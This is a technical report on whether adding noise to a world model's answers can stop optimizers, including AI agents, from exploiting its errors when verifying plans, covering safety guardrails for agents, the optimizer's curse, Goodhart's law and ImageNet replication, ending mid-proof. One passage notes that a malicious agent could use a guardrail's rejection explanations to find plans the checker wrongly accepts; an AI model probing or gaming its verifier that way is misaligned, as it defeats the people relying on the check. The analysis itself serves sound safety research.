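# Sampling error and systematic model error: what adding noise to a model's answers can protect against

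## Repeated queries to a trusted model, and the idea of adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a set of published answers can reveal about the secret data behind them. Computer scientists devised it to protect the people whose records are in a database, and the usual way to meet the limit is to add random noise to each answer. The noise was later found to also stop an analyst who asks many questions about one dataset from drawing conclusions that hold only for that dataset.

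A superficially similar problem arises in AI safety. Some researchers propose testing an AI system's plans against a model of the world before anyone carries them out. If the system submits many plans, one may pass only because the model is wrong. Adding noise to the model's answers might help, depending on why the model is wrong. Some error comes from fitting the model to a finite sample and would shrink with more data. Other error comes from false or missing assumptions, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

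### Plans, a world model and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the testing scheme in its most general form, which has three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A world model, M, predicts what a plan would lead to in the real world, W, and has to answer queries about the consequences of any output the AI system might produce. A verifier uses both to issue a guarantee, at best a formal proof, that the plan meets the specification. In one example, an AI system proposes a DNA sequence for synthesis, M relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier approves the sequence only if the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

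The guarantee is relative to M. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that M will be wrong in places and want the proof to account for that uncertainty. In their simplest example, M errs with probability at most p at each step. A plan that provably stays safe for n steps in M then stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)^n, or about 37 percent for p = 0.001 and n = 1,000. The formula holds only if p bounds the error for the plan being tested. If engineers estimated p on ordinary plans, and a search then picked this plan out of thousands because M gave it a high score, the right p for it may be much larger.

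Narrower versions of the scheme are already running. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for AI agents that operate a computer. The agent generates candidate actions, and a language model acting as a world model predicts each action's immediate effect on the screen and later effect on the task, then lists the safety policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns that list into a risk score, and actions at or below a threshold go through. If no candidate passes, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted risk and proposes new ones, up to a set number of rounds. *SafePred* reports safety scores above 97.6 percent on two benchmarks. It assumes the agent has no malicious intent, but a malicious agent could use an explanation of why M rejected a plan as a hint about what M would accept.

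Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently tested such guardrails in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* and found more mixed results. They ran four language models with a guard that blocks risky actions, asks for a revision and checks again. On office-style digital workflows, the guard raised all four models' scores for staying within safety boundaries by 3 to 10 points. On simulated household tasks, three of the four completed a smaller share of tasks in a confirmed safe way with the guard. Several models also missed many more risks when predicting beyond the next action.

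Some notation makes the failure precise. A query q is a question put to M about one plan. Write f_M(q) for M's exact answer and f_W(q) for the true value, with higher values better. The model error is

e(q) = f_M(q) − f_W(q),

the amount by which M overrates the plan. Suppose f is the probability that a plan stays within the specification, and the verifier demands at least 0.99. A plan whose true value is 0.90 passes if e(q) is 0.09 or more. In general, a bad plan passes a threshold t exactly when e(q) ≥ t − f_W(q). An exploit is a plan that somebody or something chose because M overrates it.

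### Why many answers lead to overrated plans

Here, an optimizer is any person, program or AI system that chooses plans based on the answers it has received. Selection can do harm even if the optimizer learns nothing from those answers. Suppose a planner draws up plans without any access to M, and 1 percent of them (the base rate) are overrated enough to pass wrongly. If the planner submits 100 independently drawn plans, the chance that at least one passes wrongly is about 63 percent.

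Choosing the plan with the best score makes things worse. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, study robot planners that search a learned world model for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. They write predicted cost as real cost plus an error, which is e(q) with the sign reversed, since a low cost is good. If the candidates differ little in reality and the errors are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, the winner among N candidates looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N), an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Their planner makes 9,000 cost evaluations per plan, which gives a gap of about 4.3σ. The gap then grows slowly, reaching 5.7σ at 9 million candidates, but where σ is large, the first few thousand queries are enough for error to mostly determine which plan wins.

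That formula assumes a fixed list of candidates, but real planners use each batch of answers to choose the next candidates. The cross-entropy method, which Jia and colleagues examine, draws 300 action sequences, has the model score them, keeps the ten with the best scores, and draws the next 300 from near those ten. It runs for 30 rounds. If the model overrates some region of plans, the later rounds draw mostly from that region.

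The harm varies with the task. On Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, Jia and colleagues found that the planner's cost separated successes from failures well when computed on the real outcome (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but hardly at all when computed on the model's prediction (0.54). In one case the model predicted an open door, but the door stayed half open. On PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the model's errors were small, but the search often missed good solutions. In 17 of 20 failures on the development tasks, the model ranked a known good solution above every recorded candidate. A search four times larger lowered the real cost only in settings like PushT.

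*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested a planner that searched against a scorer trained on preference labels. Harder search lowered the true return on all but one task. In a control with a perfect scorer, harder search kept or improved the return on all but one task. The loss therefore came mostly from the trained scorer's errors, which the search found.

There is also evidence of optimism that depends little on search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measures e(q) almost directly, as the return the model predicted for each executed plan minus the return the robot then received. Every planner was too optimistic, by about 2 units at the shortest planning horizon and about 2.5 at the longest, and the amount was nearly the same for every search method. The paper attributes this to the way its value estimates were trained, which biases them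 upward by design. An offset shared by all plans does not change their ranking, as Jia and colleagues point out, so it does not affect a planner that only picks the best candidate. It does affect a verifier with a fixed threshold, because it raises some bad plans above that threshold.

Some reversals of ranking are close to unavoidable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) one way while reality ranks them the other way. In the notation above, f_M(q₁) > f_M(q₂) while f_W(q₁) < f_W(q₂), and subtracting the two gives

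e(q₁) − e(q₂) > f_W(q₂) − f_W(q₁) > 0.

So the model overrates the worse policy by more than the true gap between them. The paper proves that if policies may change over time without restriction, such a pair exists for every model that does not reproduce the true ranking exactly, except in degenerate cases where all policies score alike. It proves a similar result for large sets of fixed policies. These proofs show only that the pair exists. The true gap may be tiny, and the paper's result does not establish how many queries an optimizer would need to find the pair.

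### Noisy answers and the definition of differential privacy

A noisy query mechanism answers a query q with f_M(q) + Z instead of f_M(q), where Z is a random number drawn anew for each query. The hope is that the noise will keep an optimizer from finding the places where M is wrong. Data analysis has a precise account of what adding noise achieves, but it concerns answers computed from a dataset rather than a model.

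Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives the standard definition. Let S be a dataset and let A be a randomized procedure that answers questions about it. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

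With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an output that has probability 20 percent under S′ has at most 22.1 percent under S, and the same holds with S and S′ swapped. Anyone reading the output can therefore tell very little about which of the two datasets produced it. δ is a small allowance for outputs that exceed the permitted ratio between the two probabilities. The neighbouring relation determines which pairs of datasets the guarantee covers. Defining neighbours as datasets that differ in one record suits databases of people, but other secrets need other relations.

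The amount of noise the definition requires depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest change in the exact answer when a neighbour replaces the secret. An average of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 moves by at most 0.001 if one number changes, so Δ = 0.001. *LLM-CEG* (2026) gives a harder example, a payroll whose top earner receives $1 billion a month and whose lowest earner receives $12 an hour. The gap between the two sets the sensitivity, so the noise has to be on the same scale.

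The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density proportional to exp(−|z|ε/Δ), which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero and has scale Δ/ε. Replacing the dataset by a neighbour shifts the exact answer by at most Δ. This changes the density of the noisy answer at any point by a factor of at most exp(Δ · ε/Δ) = e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ = 0. For the average of 1,000 numbers and ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.01.

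The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead. A small shift in a normal curve changes the density by an unbounded factor far out in the tails, so the mechanism needs δ > 0. The textbook calibration for ε below 1 sets the standard deviation at Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is 0.048 for the same average with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. For one number, that is worse than Laplace noise. The Gaussian mechanism is better when a procedure releases many numbers, as in the private training of neural networks that *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (2025) examines, which adds independent noise to every component of the output.

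Adding independent noise of a fixed size to each answer fails when one optimizer gets many answers, which is the case here. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a survey of differential privacy in industry, points out that an attacker can average the noise away because it centres on zero. If the attacker asks the same question 100 times and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.005. The survey's remedy is a privacy budget, in which the system tracks the total ε it has used and limits what it gives out.

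Composition rules give the total ε over many answers. In the simplest version the values add, so 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each give a total of 10. Smith informally states a better rule, in which the total after k answers is about ε√k and δ grows to about kδ. That would make the total 1 in the example, but the informal rule leaves out a constant, and the full theorem with an extra δ of 0.00001 gives about 5.9. The rule holds even when each query depends on all earlier answers, as an optimizer's queries do. It also explains why an optimizer gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the answers. To keep the total ε fixed over k queries, the mechanism must raise the noise on each answer by a factor of roughly √k, which makes each answer less accurate, and averaging k repeats only reduces the noise by √k again.

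Under the post-processing property, no computation on the answers can weaken the guarantee. If the answers satisfy ε = 0.1, so does any plan that an optimizer derives from them, regardless of its computing power, provided it has no other access to the secret. Group privacy extends the guarantee to secrets that differ in more than one record. For δ = 0, a change of g records multiplies ε by g, so at ε = 0.1 a change of ten records gives ε = 1 and a probability ratio of up to 2.7. A change of all 1,000 records gives ε = 100, which provides effectively no protection.

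### Carrying the idea over to a world model

No paper on arXiv appears to propose differential privacy for a world model that verifies plans. The idea is an analogy from data analysis, and its parts correspond as follows.

| | Data analysis | Verification of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Secret behind the answers | dataset S | world model M |
| Exact answer | average over S | f_M(q) |
| Truth | average over the distribution P that S came from | f_W(q) |
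| Who picks the next query | analyst | optimizer |
| Neighbours | datasets that differ in one record | no agreed definition |

The comparison is already weak in the row for the truth. The transfer theorem, which turns privacy plus accuracy on S into accuracy on P, depends on S being a random draw from P. M is not a random draw from W. Its designers chose its variables and assumptions, and anything they left out is missing from every answer. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, makes the related point that a model whose stated confidence is right on average may still be wrong about the plans a planner selects, because the planner keeps returning to the predictions that look most attractive.

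Two questions remain. The first is whether noise can hide a biased model's errors from an optimizer that queries it many times, yet leave the answers accurate enough for a verifier to tell a safe plan from an unsafe one. The second is which models would have to count as neighbours of M for the definition to guarantee anything about e(q), and how much noise the resulting sensitivity would require.

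## Sampling error and systematic error defined and told apart

Both of these questions depend on where a model's errors come from. M may overrate a plan because M's developers had too little data, because its equations cannot describe the real process, or because the data came from conditions unlike those in which the plan will be carried out. Errors from too little data are sampling errors, and the others are systematic.

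### Three sources of error

Two intermediate quantities separate these causes. Let f_∞(q) be the answer that the same training procedure would approach if it had unlimited data from the same source. Let f_P(q) be the plan's true value in the world the data came from, which may differ from W, the world in which somebody will act. Then

e(q) = [f_M(q) − f_∞(q)] + [f_∞(q) − f_P(q)] + [f_P(q) − f_W(q)].

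The brackets are, in order, the estimation error, the approximation error and the shift. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation holds for any model.

Suppose engineers want to know how much room a car will have to spare if it brakes from 30 metres per second on a wet road with 100 metres ahead of it. The car needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v on dry asphalt and v²/10 metres on wet asphalt, but the engineers don't know these formulas. They record 50 stops on dry asphalt, at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 20 metres per second, and fit a straight line to the stopping distances.

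| Quantity | Stopping distance (m) | Metres to spare |
|---|---|---|
| f_M: line fitted to 50 dry stops | 31 | 69 |
| f_∞: line fitted to unlimited dry stops | 33 | 67 |
| f_P: the real car on a dry road | 56 | 44 |
| f_W: the real car on a wet road | 90 | 10 |

M overrates the plan by 59 metres. Of these, 2 metres are estimation error, 23 are approximation error (a straight line cannot follow a curve) and 34 are shift. If the engineers recorded 5,000 dry stops instead of 50, they would cut the typical estimation error by a factor of ten, but M would still be wrong by about 57 metres.

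Statistical learning theory has a similar split. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) divide a model's excess average loss into approximation, estimation and optimization error, the last of which arises because training stops short of the best available fit. None of these terms can be negative, but for a single query they can take either sign, so a plan may get an accurate answer because two errors happen to cancel. A small change to the plan can then expose both. They also count biased data under estimation error, which is reasonable for listing the ways a trained model misses its objective. Here, biased data belong under shift, because collecting more of them doesn't help.

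Some training procedures pull their estimates towards a default value when data are scarce, so the estimates are off in the same direction on every sample of a given size. This error is a borderline case, but it counts as estimation error because it vanishes as the sample grows.

### Errors that stay fixed and noise that does not

Once training ends, M is a fixed function. If it has no randomness of its own, repeating a query gives the same answer with the same error e(q). In the car example, both the 2 metres of estimation error and the 57 metres of systematic error would recur each time. Sampling error is random only in the sense that another sample would have produced a different error.

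The noise Z is random in another way. Each answer gets a fresh draw, so averaging many answers removes the noise. If f_M(q) = 0.99 and f_W(q) = 0.90, the mean of many noisy answers is close to 0.99, and the error of 0.09 remains.

Some models use randomness internally. A traffic simulator might estimate a plan's chance of success from 1,000 simulated runs. If the chance inside the simulator is 0.90, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.0095. More runs will bring the estimate closer to 0.90, but they won't correct any difference between 0.90 and the chance on a real road.

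### Three tests

**Redrawing the data.** The developers collect a second sample of the same size from the same source, refit the model and put the same query to both versions. The difference between the two answers indicates the size of the estimation error. Where new data are expensive, they can refit on random subsets of the old data and adjust for the smaller size. The refits can agree and still be wrong. Every team that repeated the braking experiment, for example, would get a stopping distance near 33 metres, not near 90.

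Enlarging the sample helps tell the two errors apart. For many procedures, estimation error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves it. Any gap from reality that remains as the sample grows very large is systematic. Fresh data from the same source will reveal approximation error, since they show what f_P(q) is, but not shift, which is the difference between that source and W.

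**Error on plans chosen without M.** Somebody draws up plans without consulting the model, finds out how they turn out in W and compares the results with f_M. This measures the whole of e(q), including shift, and gives the base rate of plans that pass wrongly, but it does not identify the source of an error. The test is mainly useful for comparison: if the average error is 0.003 on these plans and 0.3 on plans an optimizer picked, selection accounts for nearly all of the error on the optimizer's plans. The test is weak for rare errors. Even if none of 100 plans passes wrongly, the true base rate could still be 3 percent, since a rate of 3 percent gives that result about one time in twenty. The test also works only where it is acceptable to let a plan fail or there is another way to learn the true outcome.

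The table shows how each component responds when somebody repeats the query or refits the model.

| | Repeat the query and average | Redraw the data and refit | Enlarge the sample and refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise Z | shrinks | unaffected | unaffected |
| Estimation error | stays | changes | shrinks |
| Approximation error | stays | stays | stays |
| Shift | stays | stays | stays |

### Four hard cases

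**A large sample from the wrong population.** A larger sample makes this error harder to notice. A measured success rate of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.0095 with 1,000 records and 0.0003 with a million. If the true rate in W is 0.80, the larger sample gives a much narrower interval around the same wrong number. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the population changes after the measurement. An autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without an intervention, but human drivers then get used to such vehicles and begin to drive more aggressively around them. The million miles no longer represent the conditions the vehicle faces. Maier and colleagues describe a version in which the model causes the change, as when a recommendation system alters the habits of the users it learned from.

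**Rare events missing from the data.** Suppose an event ruins a plan once in 10,000 attempts and the sample has 1,000 records. There is about a 90 percent chance (0.9999^1000) that the sample contains no instance of the event, in which case the model treats it as impossible. This is a sampling error, because a million records would contain about 100 instances. But the redraw test will usually miss it, because two independent samples of 1,000 both lack the event 82 percent of the time and so agree. Only a larger sample helps. If the event cannot occur at the data's source, no sample is large enough and the error is systematic.

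The million safe miles are also weaker evidence about rare events than they seem. Dalrymple and colleagues write that after a million miles without failure, the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without failure 37 percent of the time, so the record supports the claim with only about 63 percent confidence. Supporting it at the usual 95 percent level would take about three million miles without failure.

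Some of a model's errors arise by chance in training, because neural networks start from random weights and see their data in random order. Two runs on identical data therefore give different models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined 1,000 copies of an image classifier, each trained independently on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the test set varied between copies with a standard deviation of only 0.118 percentage points. The paper estimates that the standard deviation would be 0.034 points on the underlying distribution, and attributes the rest to the finite size of the test set.

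Stable averages can hide unstable answers, however. On a test set of 50,000 images, 0.118 points is 59 images. The paper finds that the spread closely matches what independent errors on different images would produce. Under that assumption, a spread of 59 images would result if the outcome on about 14,000 images were a coin toss in each training run and the outcome on the rest never changed. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but the outcome on many single images must depend on the run. An optimizer queries single plans, so it encounters this kind of variation.

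Error that varies with the training seed is not strictly sampling error, since the sample is the same in every run, and more data need not remove it. Averaging the answers of many separately trained models removes it. But once a developer deploys the model from one run, this error is as fixed as any other. An optimizer that queries the model cannot distinguish mistakes caused by a false assumption from those caused by an unlucky seed, and it does not need to in order to exploit them.

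**A test suite with wrong test cases.** A set of program tests is a small world model. The query is a program, f_M is the share of tests it passes and f_W is how well it does the job. Suppose the tests come from a large pool in which 5 percent have the wrong expected output. A correct program fails about 5 tests in a suite of 100, give or take 2, and about 500 in a suite of 10,000, give or take 22. The larger suite reduces the chance variation in the share of tests failed, but that share stays near 5 percent. If one person misread the requirements and wrote every test that way, even the redraw test would show no variation. In both cases, scores are too low for correct programs and too high for programs that reproduce the suite's mistakes, so selecting programs by score favours the latter.

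### What selection does to each kind

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the effect of choosing between options using noisy estimates of their value. Their simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options, each worth zero. The estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation one. A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate expects a value of 0.85 on average and gets zero, although each estimate is unbiased.

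The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the 2006 paper's figures for this case, which were too low. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

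Suppose 1,000 equally good plans have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24, so M overrates the winner by about 0.032 on average. The formula σ√(2 ln N) from the previous section gives 0.037, an overestimate that becomes more accurate slowly as N grows. If the errors are pure estimation error, a sample 100 times larger reduces the figure to about 0.003. The figure is also smaller if the errors are correlated, since 1,000 plans with similar errors behave like a much smaller number of independent ones.

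Suppose instead that a false assumption in M inflates the scores of ten of the 1,000 plans by 0.3. An optimizer that queries all 1,000 will choose one of the ten, and that plan's score will be too high by the full 0.3, plus about 0.015 from picking the luckiest of the ten. More data would not reduce the 0.3. Testers who drew 20 plans at random would have an 82 percent chance of seeing none of the ten, and the average inflation over all 1,000 plans is 0.003. A model can therefore do well in tests on ordinary plans and still be badly wrong about the plan the optimizer chooses.

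Even when estimates are unbiased, picking the action with the highest estimate works less well if some estimates are more uncertain than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that err by about $2, and five others are worth −$20 each, with estimates that err by about $100. The action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad five about 90 percent of the time.

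Smith and Winkler propose correcting for random errors with a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards what the decision-maker expected beforehand, and pulls harder the noisier the estimate is. If true values vary between plans with a standard deviation of 0.05 and errors have one of 0.01, the adjustment keeps a fraction 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.01²), or 96 percent, of an estimate's distance from the average. This is the right correction for the random errors, but if M overrates a plan by 0.3, it removes only 0.012 of that error and leaves 0.288. The inflated score counts as evidence of a very good plan because the adjustment's assumptions don't allow for an error that large. Arbital makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that a wide enough search will also find flaws in the prior or the error estimates.

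These are different mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. In David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification, the optimizer's curse is the regressional form. The measure equals the true value plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. According to Arbital, Garrabrant observed that this can be fairly harmless. If the measure and the true value are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, an option three standard deviations above the mean on the measure is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the true value, and picking the option with the highest measure is still the best strategy.

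The other forms do not have that property. In the extremal form, the measure tracks the true value over the ordinary range but fails far outside it, as the straight line does for a car at 30 metres per second. The causal form occurs when someone changes something that was only correlated with good outcomes in the data, and the correlation breaks. In the adversarial form, another agent knows the measure and adjusts its behaviour to score well. Approximation error and shift produce the extremal and causal forms, and an adversary can exploit either kind of error.

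Arbital makes a similar distinction for an AI system that is learning what people value. Better information closes the gap between the system's current estimate and the formal target it was given, but not any gap between that target and what people really want. In this report's notation, more data move f_M towards f_∞ but do not change the distance from f_∞ to f_W.

### The guarantee of (1 − p)^n under selection

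The (1 − p)^n guarantee in a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how selection can undermine a correct formula. It is a lower bound on a product of n factors, each the chance that M is right at one step given that it was right at every earlier step. For p = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.905. The steps need not be independent, but every factor must be at least 1 − p along the particular plan that somebody will carry out.

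Whether the guarantee holds for the chosen plan depends on the kind of error. Suppose the errors come from fresh chance events that M leaves out, such as a component that has a 0.001 probability of breaking at each step, whatever the plan. M's scores contain no information about when the component will break, so choosing plans by their scores cannot favour those during which it will break. The guarantee of 0.905 therefore holds for the chosen plan as well as for any other.

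Now suppose M is wrong in a fixed set of situations, which make up one in every 1,000 that plans run into. A 100-step plan made without using M again has a 0.905 chance of avoiding all of them. But if an optimizer compares 50 such plans, and each error raises a plan's score above that of any error-free plan, the optimizer picks an error-free plan only if all 5,000 steps avoid the bad situations. The probability of that is 0.7 percent. If only half of the errors raise the score, the probability of picking an error-free plan is still at most about 8 percent.

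This is consistent with the footnote, which describes p as what "we have reason to believe", because learning that a plan won a search by M's own scores gives us reason to believe something new about that plan. The formula remains valid if p bounds the error for every plan the optimizer can reach, not just the average plan. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something close to this when they say that the world model should, where feasible, conservatively overestimate the possible effects of the AI system. For human behaviour, they suggest that M specify a set of possible responses and that the verifier check the plan against all of them. Such a bound holds however much the optimizer searches, provided the set includes what people actually do. It also makes the system less useful, since a verifier that allows for so many possibilities will reject many safe plans.

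### ImageNet as a measured case

One well-studied attempt to measure the two kinds of error separately comes from machine learning. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images. The test set corresponds to M, each classifier to a plan, and the research community to the optimizer, because it chose designs by their scores. Many people expected that the scores had come to reflect those particular images.

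Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Every classifier they tested did worse on it than on the original set, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The researchers split the drop into three parts: sampling error in the new test set, the classifiers' adaptation to the original one, and a difference between the populations the two sets were drawn from.

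Sampling luck was easy to bound, because with 10,000 images a 95 percent confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either side of the measured accuracy. To look for adaptation, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer classifiers. If years of tuning had fitted designs to the old images, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less, and each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining possible explanation was a difference between the populations of images. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from the same pool of photographs, and the sets differed only in how often paid annotators had agreed that an image showed its label.

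| Rule for choosing images | Average agreement among annotators | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the agreement rates of the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Agreement of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest agreement | 0.93 | +2.1 |

A seemingly minor choice changed accuracy by 14 points, far more than sampling error could. Recht and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a difference in population.

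Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, accepted the drop but disputed its meaning. Recht and colleagues had used about ten annotators per image to get an unbiased but noisy estimate of its agreement rate, then picked new images whose estimates matched the old ones. The new images they chose from were generally of lower quality, so a high estimate among them was more often due to chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The coins they keep appear to always land heads, and only new flips can show that they don't.

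The paper shows the size of the effect with a simple model. With n annotators per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended distribution and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool, where α and β describe the spread of quality in the pool. If α and β are both 2, ten annotators leave 29 percent of the test set effectively unfiltered, and 40 annotators leave 9 percent. More images would not have reduced either figure.

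Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 new annotators about each image. Agreement was 85.2 percent for the old images and 80.7 percent for the new ones, compared with the 71 and 73 percent that Recht and colleagues had measured. Stricter screening of annotators probably explains part of the overall rise. But the bias also appeared in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues matched images using five annotators and checked them against the others, the first five had overstated agreement by 2 to 3 points. After correcting for the bias, they estimate that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remain unexplained. The correction also reduces the 1.1-for-1 gain to about 1.0, so there is no longer a sign that newer classifiers are more robust, and there is still no sign of adaptation.

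Later work found further systematic causes. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 classifiers and examined the effect of images that show several objects. The standard score accepts only one label per image and marks other correct labels as errors. About 16 percent of the old images have more than one valid label, against 48 percent of the new ones. The drop in accuracy was 6 to 14 points by the standard score and 0 to 11 when any valid label counted. It was 0 to 6 on a stricter measure of whether a classifier finds all the labels, though a point on that scale isn't the same as a point of ordinary accuracy. As with the faulty test suite, the test marks some correct answers as wrong, and here it does so at different rates in the two versions. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*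 (2023) conjectures that timing also mattered, since some of the new photographs date from 2012 to 2014, when the style of pictures on Instagram was spreading. These explanations may overlap, so their shares of the drop cannot be added up.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if tuning to the old test set had inflated every classifier's score on it by the same number of points, their comparison of older and newer designs would not have revealed it. Ruling that out would take a true redraw, such as a second test set that the dataset's creators had split off at random and kept hidden for years, but Recht and colleagues knew of none.

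## Why noise prevents overfitting to a sample

Years of reuse caused no visible overfitting to the ImageNet test set, but other test sets have shown it. Kaggle, a company that runs data analysis competitions, scores submissions on a fixed test set during a competition and rescores the best entries on unused data at the end. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the reused set. Adding noise to the answers limits this kind of error, and the theorem that proves this relies on assumptions about both the data and the noise.

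The theorem is about statistical queries, which are functions φ that give each possible record a value between 0 and 1. A query's true answer, φ(P), is its average value over the distribution P that the records come from. Its sample answer, φ(S), is its average over the n records in S. A classifier's accuracy is a statistical query in which φ is 1 for records the classifier gets right and 0 for all others. Proportions are also statistical queries, as are correlations after rescaling. The gap φ(S) − φ(P), the counterpart of e(q), is entirely sampling error.

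If an analyst picks φ before seeing any data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap larger than τ to 2·exp(−2τ²n). With 10,000 records, a gap above 0.05 has a probability below 10⁻²¹. This bound can fail when the analyst is adaptive, meaning that earlier answers influence the choice of the next query.

### A majority vote with nothing to learn

Suppose each of 10,000 records has a label of +1 or −1, decided by a fair coin. Each record also has 2,500 predictors, each set to +1 or −1 by a separate coin flip. The predictors contain no information about the label, so every classifier is right on 50 percent of new records.

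The analyst asks for the correlation between each predictor and the label, which is the sample average of their product and lies between −1 and 1. The true correlations are all zero, but the sample correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The analyst flips each predictor whose sample correlation is negative, so all the correlations become positive, with an average of 0.01·√(2/π), or about 0.008. The average predictor then agrees with the label on about 50.4 percent of the sample.

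The analyst then takes a majority vote of the 2,500 flipped predictors. For a given record in the sample, each predictor adds +1 to a total if it agrees with the label and −1 if it does not. The total has a mean of 2,500 × 0.008 = 20 and a standard deviation of √2,500 = 50. The majority is right when the total is positive, which happens with probability Φ(20/50) = 0.655, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The vote is therefore about 65 percent accurate on the sample, although its true accuracy is 50 percent.

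With k predictors, the ratio inside Φ is √(2k/(πn)). Dwork and colleagues derive the same expression for a version with normally distributed attributes. In their version, an analyst who combines d attributes by their signs finds an average score of √(2d/(πn)), although the true score is zero.

The largest error among the 2,500 correlations would typically be below 0.04. The large error is in the final query, which the analyst built from the earlier answers. For a query chosen in advance, the probability of a gap of 0.155 would be at most 2·exp(−480).

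### The same vote with noisy answers

Now suppose the analyst receives each correlation with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 added. The sample correlation contributes a spread of only 0.01 to the reported number, so the noise mostly decides its sign. The correlation between the exact and the reported values is

0.01 / √(0.01² + 0.05²) = 0.196.

The analyst's choice of whether to flip a predictor now matches the sample in only 56 percent of cases, little better than a coin toss. The average gain from flipping is multiplied by the same factor of 0.196, falling from 0.008 to 0.00157. The total for one record has a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 50, so the vote scores about 53 percent on the sample (Φ(3.9/50) = 0.531) instead of 65 percent.

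The typical error of each answer rose from 0.01 to about 0.05, so the noise would now hide a predictor with a true correlation of 0.03, which the exact answers would usually reveal. In return, the analyst can use the same sample to judge the vote almost as reliably as a fresh one.

Since 0.196 is 1/√26, an analyst with 26 times as many predictors, 65,000 in all, would again reach 65 percent on the sample despite the noise. To keep the gap constant, the noise must grow with √k, as the composition rules require.

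### Proof that private answers generalize on average

The proof treats the analyst and the noisy mechanism as one randomized procedure A, which takes a sample S and outputs a query φ = A(S), such as the majority vote. If the answers are (ε, δ)-differentially private, so is A, by the post-processing property. The claim is that

|E[φ(S)] − E[φ(P)]| ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ,

where E averages over the draw of the sample and all the randomness in A. Dwork and colleagues call this result folklore, and Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, credit it to the computer scientist Frank McSherry.

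1. Write the sample average record by record: E[φ(S)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[A(S)(xᵢ)]. This is only the definition of an average.

2. Draw a fresh record x′ from P and let Sᵢ be the sample with x′ in place of xᵢ. S and Sᵢ differ in one record, so privacy gives E[A(S)(xᵢ)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(Sᵢ)(xᵢ)] + δ. To see this, apply the definition of privacy to the event that the output function exceeds t at xᵢ, then integrate over t from 0 to 1. This step holds for any two neighbouring samples and does not need independence.

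3. Exchange xᵢ and x′. On the right-hand side, A ran on x′ and somebody evaluated its output on xᵢ. **Independence enters here.** Both records are draws from P, independent of each other and of the other n − 1 records, so swapping their names changes no probability. Hence E[A(Sᵢ)(xᵢ)] = E[A(S)(x′)].

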